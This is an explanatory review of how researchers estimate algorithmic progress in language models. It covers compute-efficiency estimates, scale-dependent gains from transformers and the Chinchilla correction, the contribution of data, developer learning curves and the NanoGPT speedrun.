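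Measures of catch-up progress can reasonably leave out the computation used to train the teacher, because a follower doesn't have to train a model that already exists. Scher therefore includes distilled models. But a developer trying to surpass every existing model can't rely on an equally capable teacher, so the factor of 4 isn't available at the frontier. A company can still distill from a larger model of its own, but then it has to train that model too. Followers can't always count on having a teacher either. Scher cites a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models.

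Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to relate capability to the compute used in a model's own final training run. Including them lowered the estimated gain from about 6 times a year to about 5, which suggests that distillation had little effect on the estimate. But this test is weak because companies often don't disclose distillation. OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, and some of the models in the main estimate were probably distilled too.

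### Efficiency inferred from prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly finished models have become more efficient to run. It uses prices because companies rarely publish how much compute an answer takes. For each model, it calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark, which depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the model writes. The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year.

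Part of that decline came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer to customers. Competition between these companies should keep prices close to costs. Gundlach and colleagues then divided the price decline for these models by the improvement in hardware, about 1.3 times a year. For GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports the resulting gain as 3.22 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

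The gain of 3.22 comes after dividing by 1.3 for better hardware, so the price itself fell by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If hardware improved by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates for recent chips, the gain from algorithms would be 2.8 instead. That difference is much smaller than the width of the confidence interval. Tadepalli also points out that the estimate relies on a few open models over a short period, from April 2024 to November 2025, and that the rate depends strongly on which score is used.

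Reducing the compute needed to run a model can increase the compute needed to train it. Developers often train a small model on far more text, even though a larger model could reach the same performance with less training compute, because the small model costs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting the compute per answer ten-fold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Reasoning models can do the reverse, using more compute per answer to make up for less training.

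The gain of about 3 times a year is close to the 2.7 times that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training, and Tadepalli takes this as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guesses about 4 times a year. But the measurements cover different years and different parts of a model's cost, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

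### What each estimate holds fixed

The higher estimates come mostly from recent models, so algorithmic progress may have sped up. Ho and colleagues tested for this and found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but their data end in 2023. The later studies also use benchmark scores instead of loss, which lets post-training count as progress, and Scher's estimate includes savings from distillation and longer reasoning. These broader measures would tend to give higher estimates even if the underlying pace had stayed the same.

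Tadepalli reports another recent estimate, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which works out to the same performance needing 3.6 times less computation each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 37. Most of the figures below fall within that interval.

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | What else can affect the result | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's performance in 2012 | The choice of an old, low standard | 1.7 |
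| Erdil and Besiroglu | Performance in image recognition | The form of the fitted equation | 2.5 (1.4–8) |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | Better data; differences between developers | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability across 38 benchmarks | Post-training; the value of k from 12 models | 6 (1–50) |
| Scher | A score on an index of ten benchmarks | Distillation; longer reasoning; wasteful first models | 16–60 |
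| Gundlach and colleagues | A score on GPQA Diamond, for running models | Profit margins; extra training of small models | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |

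## Which changes saved the computation, and at what scale

The estimates above compare whole models from different years, so they measure a saving without identifying the inventions behind it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify those inventions by training small language models with old and new components. They wanted to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for 2012 to 2023.

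### Swapping out single components

The experiments began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each ablation swapped in an older component and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Older component | Gain in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling of the network's internal numbers) before attention | Normalization after attention | 1.87 |
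| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalization (RMSNorm) | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

The gains are also smaller than the literature suggests. Papers that propose a method usually report a larger gain than later papers that compare it with alternatives.

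The combined gain from the changes in the table is also smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalization, word-order encoding and schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the retro model needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. For this comparison, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

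They attribute this to old components working worse among new ones than among the components they were designed for. If so, a developer who tests each new idea separately and multiplies the results will overstate the total. The size of the overstatement is less clear, because the figure of 1.33 comes from lines fitted to many runs, and a comparison of individual runs gives 2.7, much closer to 3.55. For the LSTM, individual runs give 5.9, which is even further from 21.7.

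### A gain that grows with the run

A gain of 7.9 leaves almost all of the 22,000 unexplained. But it applies to very small training runs, and the gain might be larger at frontier scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f of compute C, instead of a single number:

> the old method with C operations performs as well as the new method with C ÷ f(C) operations

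One small experiment is enough to measure the improvement if f is the same for every C. Otherwise, the improvement is scale-dependent, and an estimate of its value at the frontier based on a small experiment can be badly wrong.

They trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached with a given amount of compute:

> LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
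>
> transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain however large the run. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as runs grow. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that an LSTM would need to match a transformer (approximately, because the published exponents are rounded):

| Operations used by the transformer | Operations an LSTM would need | Gain |
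|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²² | 540 |
| 10²² | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Droppo and Elibol had already found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs in speech recognition. Neither the choice between AdamW and stochastic gradient descent nor the four changes in the retro transformer made much difference to the exponent.

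An invention that saves more computation at larger scales can look like steady yearly progress. Suppose a company switches from LSTMs to transformers when the gain is 20-fold and never improves its methods again, but its training runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for frontier models.

| Years after the switch | Compute relative to the first run | Gain over an LSTM |
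|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 18 | 61 |
| 4 | 311 | 185 |
| 6 | 5,489 | 565 |

The company's algorithms improve by 75% a year when the baseline is the LSTM, but not at all when it is the company's first transformer. Both results are accurate, but only the second baseline shows what would happen if the company stopped enlarging its runs.

Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to models of many sizes, which should in principle protect them from this mistake. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the method should find no progress if later models with the same compute were no better. The commenter adds that the correlation between time and compute still makes the results very noisy. Anson Ho, the first author of the original estimate, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain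 might come from scaling up a few such changes.

### Bigger networks or more text

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger network. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the network and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

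Gundlach and colleagues use Hoffmann's scaling law to estimate how much compute this correction saves. For a run of 10²³ operations, Kaplan's recipe gives 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the best division under Hoffmann's equation is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. With the best division, a model needs only about a seventh of the compute to reach the same loss as Kaplan's recipe. At 10²¹ operations the compute saving is only a factor of 1.8, and near 10¹⁹ the two recipes perform equally well.

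Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 because it made little difference until runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

The estimate assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recipe exactly, but they didn't. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, Kaplan's recipe gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. According to Hoffmann's equation, the correction would have reduced GPT-3's compute by a factor of about 3, compared with 11 for a model that followed the recipe. This probably affects how the savings are divided among the changes more than it affects the total, because the transformers in the scaling experiments already had a balanced division of compute.

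The latest version of the paper accounts for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms, which leaves a factor of about 2.7 for everything else. Earlier versions and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML 2026 conference put the total at 6,930. The paper was meant to explain a 22,000-fold gain, which is 6.5 times the revised total. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small inventions could make up the difference.

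### How far to trust the extrapolation

The main weakness is that the experiments were much smaller than frontier training runs. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 20 million, and the final experiments all ran within three days on eight chips. The largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves by about five orders of magnitude for the transformer and eight for the LSTM.

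The total gain is therefore sensitive to small errors in the slope. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is firmer than the total. The modern and retro transformers also have slightly different exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat this difference as negligible, but over seven orders of magnitude of computation it would double the gain between the two transformers.

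The LSTM baseline is also uncertain. LSTM developers normally used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing a small dataset. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, the same drop would otherwise take about eight times the compute, which is as large as the whole measured gain from LSTM to modern transformer at small scale. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better LSTM recipe might narrow the gap further.

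Historical results provide a partial check on the fitted curves. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues) compares the original transformers of 2017 with the best translation systems of the time. One transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations and did at least as well as a rival that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold gain. A larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations and did about as well as a group of models that used 1.2 × 10²¹, a 52-fold gain. At those sizes, the curves imply gains over an LSTM of about 145-fold and 310-fold. The comparison doesn't refute the curves, because the rivals were not plain LSTMs and the task was translation. But it suggests that the transformer's real advantage over the best alternatives was several times smaller than those figures.

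Sanderson and colleagues wanted to know whether restrictions on chips would stop AI progress, so they sorted inventions into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they classify the transformer as compute-dependent. In their experiments on small models of two sizes, the compute-independent inventions together gave a gain of up to 3.5, well above the 1.33 for the retro transformer. The compute-dependent inventions made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one. This fits the idea of scale dependence but doesn't show a benefit at large scale, for which Sanderson and colleagues had to rely on published results.

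Sanderson and colleagues count mixture of experts as compute-dependent, with a gain of about 7, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of at most 2 because they couldn't test the technique properly in small models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers that both find the gain rises with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² operations, and the other estimates 20 at 10²⁰. These estimates are too far apart to settle the size of the gain, but they make a constant gain of at most 2 look doubtful.

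If most of the progress depended on scale, it would have been slower without larger runs. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain at the frontier from 2017 to 2025 with a 155-fold gain for runs that stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. In the smaller runs, efficiency doubles about every 13 months rather than about every 7, and almost all of the gain comes from the switch to transformers. Larger runs may also make such inventions easier to find, because even a badly built transformer would beat a carefully tuned LSTM at today's scale, while careful tuning could hide the difference at a small scale.

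None of these comparisons measures much of the value of inventions that make large training runs possible. Some normalization methods save little compute but keep training stable, and FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations. A developer might remove them from a small model and see almost no difference, then find that a large model can't be trained without them.

### Amodei's estimate of four times a year

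Dario Amodei's guess of a factor of about 4 a year is much higher than the small experiments suggest. In a 2025 essay, he uses the term "compute multiplier" for an improvement that achieves the same result for less money. He writes that every frontier company finds multipliers of about 1.2 regularly, 2 sometimes, and 10 occasionally.

A yearly gain of 4x seems plausible. One improvement of 2x and four of 1.2x would multiply to about 4.1x if their gains didn't overlap. Amodei also sees unpublished results from Anthropic, including improvements in data that outsiders can't test. But if gains overlap as they did in the retro transformer, a company would need considerably more improvements to reach 4x.

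Byrnes thinks the figure is too high. He calculates that it implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, a period in which Amodei's teams already used transformers. Excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes can find less than a 10-fold gain since 2018 from better architectures, optimizers and similar changes. Methods that let models handle long texts could add something, though he doesn't know how much. He suspects that much of the remainder comes from counting utilization and hardware gains twice.

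For example, suppose a company trains at 60% utilization. It then doubles its number of chips, and the extra communication lowers utilization to 40%. Its engineers restore it to 60%, which they may reasonably call a multiplier of 1.5. An analyst who multiplies 1.5 for algorithms by 2 for compute gets 3, but the company performs only twice as many operations as before. Similar double counting can happen when engineers adapt training to a shorter number format on a new chip, because the saving may already appear in the chip's higher speed per dollar.

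Published utilization figures support part of this criticism. Another commenter on Byrnes's post lists 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The 39% is close to what Meta reported for Llama 3.1. Engineers did a lot of work over those years, but it mostly kept utilization from falling as clusters grew.

But Amodei's wording allows a more favorable reading. He says an earlier estimate of 1.68 times a year left out hardware and efficiency, and then gives 4 as today's number. If 4 covers everything that lowers the cost of a given result, it doesn't double-count anything. Dividing it by a hardware gain of 1.3 to 1.5 times a year would leave 2.7 to 3.1 for algorithms, data and utilization. Someone would count hardware twice only by multiplying the 4 by falling hardware costs.

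Amodei's comments on DeepSeek fit this reading, since they concern training costs. As quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, he expected a model as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to cost 3 to 4 times less after a year. He considered DeepSeek-V3 worse by a factor of about 2 in compute, so a cost about 8 times lower would be normal.

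Amodei also says "today", so the rate need not apply to the whole seven years. If it had climbed steadily from 1.68 in 2020 to 4 in 2025, the gain over five years would be about 120-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold at a constant rate of 4. Byrnes finds this reading too charitable, partly because easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020. Others reply that many more researchers now work on the problem. Byrnes stresses that he has no experience of training language models and remains confused about what Amodei meant. He argues convincingly against treating 4 as a pure measure of better algorithms, but he doesn't show that costs fell more slowly than Amodei thinks.

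### GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy estimates that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost OpenAI about $43,000, for 32 chips running 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour (quoted in Willison, 2026). By the end of January 2026, his open project nanochat could train a model with a slightly higher score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The models are compared on CORE, a combined score on 22 evaluations.

The cost had therefore fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits better chips, faster software such as a newer FlashAttention, better algorithms such as the optimizer Muon, and better data. He doesn't say how much each contributed. Byrnes offers a rough guess:

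| Source | Factor | Share in logarithmic terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimization for the chips and training set-up | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The four factors multiply to 600 because Byrnes chose them to show that his account could fit the total. The factor for hardware comes from a 30% yearly improvement over seven years. The others are much less certain, and a larger factor for optimization with a smaller one for data would fit equally well.

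GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs didn't contribute to the fall in cost. Training a model of this grade takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, according to nanochat's documentation, and the Chinchilla correction has little effect at that small scale.

The record on the project's leaderboard has since fallen to 2.02 hours, set in March 2026, which would cost about $48 at the same hourly rate. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026) lists a record of 1.65 hours, or about $40, but the page is AI-generated and less reliable.

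Most of the improvement between January and March came from data. Shorter numbers and larger batches cut the time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours. A different training dataset then cut it to 2.02, about three quarters of the total gain in logarithmic terms. (The last model also scored slightly lower than the one before it, though still above GPT-2, so a small part of the saving may reflect less overshoot.)

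### The share that comes from data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. But Millidge sees signs that algorithms have begun to matter more, including new forms of attention and the Muon optimizer. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and receives a reward for success. This needed new algorithms, but it also works because pre-training on good data has made models capable enough to succeed occasionally and learn from those successes.

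Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public dataset, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss isn't a fair measure for models trained on different text.

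At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12.0-fold gain, and switching from the GPT-2 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. These results are reasonably close to Byrnes's guesses of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens, all from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset came from a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out text that would improve a model.

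The gains overlap here too. Patel and Han call them mostly independent because separate effects for the model and the data, added together, explain 88% of the variation in scores. But the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to 44, while changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. If a joint gain of 15 applied to nanochat, hardware and optimization would have to account for a factor of 40, not the 15 in Byrnes's breakdown. The benchmarks and recipes differ, so this is only a reason not to treat his four factors as measurements.

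The choice of benchmark also affects the share of the savings credited to data. The Pile, a 2020s dataset that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse in these tests than the Reddit-based one from 2019. The benchmarks hardly test such material, and a benchmark of coding or legal knowledge might well have reversed the order. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, with runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, by Li and colleagues, who claim a 10-fold gain for their own filtered dataset. Most of the common web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of 3 of one another.

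The effects of data and algorithms are much harder to separate in published models. A commenter on Byrnes's post notes that Gopher, a 2021 model from Google's DeepMind, matched two 2023 model families on a benchmark of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter cites this as evidence of undisclosed algorithmic improvements. Byrnes replies that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the gap equally well.

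People also disagree about what counts as data. A program selected the text in FineWeb-Edu, the educational dataset behind nanochat's January result. Training text can also be generated by another model, in which case the better data comes from a better algorithm. Patel and Han's experiment measures how much a developer gains by switching datasets, but it doesn't separate the contribution of collecting text from that of inventing ways to filter it.

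The benefit of filtering may shrink at larger scales, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has too little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can train on it and still learn what is useful. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. They did not test synthetic text or material that companies pay experts to write, both of which could add to the supply of text.

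## What developers learn by training models repeatedly

Researchers can use ablations and dataset swaps to trace a saving to a component or a body of text, but these methods don't show whether a developer's experience training many models makes the next one cheaper to train. To draw a learning curve for AI developers, an analyst first has to decide what counts as a unit of experience.

### Choosing a unit

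Aircraft plants could count planes. A developer's experience could be counted in training runs, in cumulative compute, or in tokens served to customers.

Suppose a developer trains one large model a year for five years. Each run uses 5 times the compute of the one before, the number of tokens served grows tenfold a year, and the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls to a third each year, or 81-fold by the fifth run. The learning rate that fits this fall depends on the unit:

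| Unit of experience | Growth of the cumulative total | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 5-fold | 85% |
| Compute | 781-fold | 37% |
| Tokens served | 11,111-fold | 28% |

All three curves match the total fall in cost, but they predict very different future costs. If the developer now trains five small models, each with 1% of the last run's compute, its number of runs doubles, and the curve based on runs predicts that cost will fall another 85%. The curve based on compute predicts a fall of 3%, and the curve based on tokens served predicts no change until customers use the models.

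The best unit of experience probably depends on what people are learning. Engineers learn about hardware failures by accumulating chip-hours, since a small cluster rarely fails. They learn to prepare data and launch jobs by doing more runs, large or small. Serving customers teaches a company a lot about running models but little about pre-training. Some of this knowledge loses value when the company buys new chips, as aircraft makers' experience did when they switched to a different plane.

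### What gets easier with repetition

Developers have most clearly improved at handling interruptions. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips in 2021 and early 2022 and published the logbook. In about two months, hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and Meta estimated more than 70 automatic restarts as well. In 2024, Meta reported 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned, during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips. Only three needed significant manual work.

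Relative to the size of the cluster, that is one unplanned interruption per 2,100 chip-days for Llama, compared with roughly one per 570 for OPT. The chips were different and Meta may have counted differently, so the comparison is rough. The cost of an interruption also depends on how quickly training resumes:

> share of time lost = interruptions per day × hours lost per interruption ÷ 24

Llama's training run had 8.6 interruptions a day. Meta reported losing less than 10% of its time, which is under 17 minutes per interruption on average. If each interruption had lasted an hour, it would have lost 36%. Practice surely helped, but Meta had also paid engineers to write tools that found faults and restarted jobs faster. Other developers don't automatically benefit from this work. An unstable cluster delayed the Olmo 3 team, for example.

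Loss spikes, sudden jumps in a model's prediction error, have also become rarer in some recent runs. Google saw about 20 of them while training the largest version of PaLM in 2022. Each time, it returned to a copy saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of data. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 20 times as much text as PaLM, with no spikes, according to a comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Moonshot used the optimizer Muon with an added cap on the numbers that attention produces. It developed the cap after seeing those numbers grow dangerously large in a smaller run.

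Developers also save money by choosing settings in small runs. Twenty trials at a thousandth of the final compute add 2% to the bill, while trying one more setting at full size doubles the bill. This works only if the results of small runs predict those of large ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Predictions are less reliable for some choices, such as the fine-tuning settings that the Olmo 3 team had to test at full size.

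Repeating the same job on the same kind of chip can also bring quick gains. In MLPerf, an industry competition, companies train Llama 3.1 405B to a fixed target. Between two rounds in 2025, Nvidia raised the performance of each Blackwell chip by 42% while using almost the same number of chips, enough to cut the cost of computation by 30%. Nvidia credits its overall speedup to general software improvements and a recipe for training with 4-bit numbers, so practice can explain only part of the gain. The results also come from Nvidia itself, which had an incentive to perform well in the competition.

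Developers lose some of these gains when the hardware changes. Byrnes guesses that engineers could speed up a careless first version of a training program perhaps 20-fold on fixed hardware, and could still find a 3-fold gain many months into the work. They have to redo much of that work for new chips and bigger clusters, which helps explain why utilization hasn't risen steadily.

Code, data and finished models are the easiest things to reuse. On one public leaderboard of open models, 770 entries build on 211 base models. Most of those developers skipped the expensive part of training by starting from a model someone else had trained.

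### Are some developers better at training?

If experience matters, developers should differ in how much performance they get from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested for such differences with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

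> log-odds of the score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), with scores adjusted for guessing. All models released at about the same time share a period effect, and all models from one developer share a developer effect. An effect of x is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.789). The effect for the latest period is 0.692, so developers in general then needed 10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5 times less compute for a given score than in the first period.

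Mertens and colleagues then broke down two changes, the rise in the best score and the shrinking of the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%:

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
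| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30% to 85% while compute grew about 5,000-fold. Compute explains an estimated 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, or roughly 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. Below the frontier, better methods matter more. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to a 50-fold drop in the compute needed to score 15%.

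The frontier result depends on applying one slope to models of every size. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of major developers' models, the slope was 0.467 instead of 0.789. At that slope, a 5,000-fold increase in compute adds 1.7 to the log-odds, about 70% of the total rise, instead of 2.9. Compute would still be the largest cause, but methods could account for more of the rise. GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside estimate, though the main conclusion holds when models whose compute came from the least certain source are excluded.

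Estimated efficiency varies widely between developers. Microsoft is estimated to be 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, but it is so uncertain that OpenAI may have no advantage.

A developer effect can include anything that a company does better than others throughout the period. Mertens and colleagues mention fine-tuning strategies, good datasets, teacher models and engineering skill. It would also include talented staff, past research and production experience. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by bigger models, and the compute behind that text isn't counted in the Phi models' total. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and distilling the original into what was left, so part of the 50-fold saving reflects a teacher whose compute wasn't counted.

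The equation is also poor at detecting the effect of experience, because it gives each developer a constant effect while experience grows. Suppose every developer needs 20% less compute with each model it trains. If they all release models at the same pace, the gain is counted in the period effect. If one releases models faster than the rest, its extra gain over time is counted in the remainder, which is also where changes in a developer's methods appear, according to Mertens and colleagues.

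Even after accounting for who made them and when, models from the major developers at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Learning could explain some of this spread, but so could specialization, fine-tuning and luck. A company with a strong record can evidently still train an inefficient model.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, many people repeatedly train a small language model to the same target. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants use eight H100 chips and a fixed stream of web text, and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. They may change almost anything else. Each record comes with a description of what changed, and usually with the code and logs, which makes the speedrun one of the best public histories of a falling training cost.

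| Date | Record | Training time | Named change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1 | 45 minutes | Starting program |
| October 2024 | 3 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimizer |
| November 2024 | 12 | 5.03 minutes | FlexAttention, a library for efficient attention |
| January 2025 | 20 | 2.99 minutes | Several changes to attention and the optimizer |
| September 2025 | 29 | 2.73 minutes | FlashAttention 3 and shorter documents |
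| October 2025 | 41 | 2.35 minutes | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). In June the record was 79.7 seconds, and Wang (2026) reported that the company Recursive claimed 77.34 seconds, which would be a 35-fold speedup in two years.

The series doesn't follow a single learning curve. The time fell by 62% between records 10 and 20, 21% between records 20 and 40, and 39% between records 40 and 77. Stricter timing rules after record 21 hide about 3% of the second drop. The number of records is also a poor measure of experience, because it leaves out all the failed runs.

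Most of the early gain came from learning more from each token. By early 2025, the program was 15 times as fast as the original and used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, about 14 times fewer. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) likewise estimates that everything other than reducing the number of operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole history. But in the log, three engineering changes (two PyTorch upgrades and a better way of spreading Muon's work across chips) together contributed a factor of about 1.3. Both figures can be right if other changes lowered utilization, which is plausible because fixed overheads take up a larger share of a shorter run.

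For the later records, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes made in 2025. The estimated savings add up to 19 seconds for changes to the model and its training, and 9 seconds for engineering changes.

### Practice and search in the speedrun

The speedrun's log lists changes but not how people thought of them, so it only partly shows which gains came from practice and which from search. Adjusting existing settings is probably the closest thing to practice. Up to record 41, the records that list only adjusted settings account for about 2% of the gain in logarithmic terms. Including record 2, which tuned the optimizer but also changed how the model encodes word order, raises this to 14%. Many other records combine tuning with a new component, so the true share could be higher.

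The research organization METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from, with help from an AI model:

| Origin of the idea | Gain | Share in logarithmic terms |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7 | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6 | 14% |

More than half of the gain therefore came from applying research that others had already done. Someone fitting a learning curve would attribute all of it to the contestants' experience. Inventions became more common once contestants had used up the obvious techniques from existing research. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later records.

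In a second study, METR (2026) estimated the labor behind the records. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of them and had an AI model estimate the hours for every record, including those six, from its code and related discussion. Since about record 19, each 1% improvement has taken around 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, compared with about $200 for earlier improvements. An original change took about eight times as much work per 1% as a copied one. The hours are very uncertain. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours and the AI model estimated seven. METR also leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent during the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this time would add 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported.

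The contributors got better with practice. One contributor's first record took about 70 hours, mostly to learn the program and the rules, while the latest, which was unusually easy, took about 10 minutes. But neither contributor thought that finding improvements had become faster overall, because their tools and intuition improved while the remaining ideas became scarcer. The steady 16 hours per 1% is consistent with these two effects canceling out, but also with neither effect existing.

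Experiments with AI agents roughly show what repetition achieves with few new ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents do about 10,000 runs in a related contest to reach a target in the fewest training steps. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. The agents were good at testing settings and combining methods but needed records set by humans to keep improving. METR gave agents up to $10,000 each to improve on a speedrun record from March 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 improved on it by about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 1%. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants that mostly rearranged a few settings. The contest's maintainer described such changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help less with other models.

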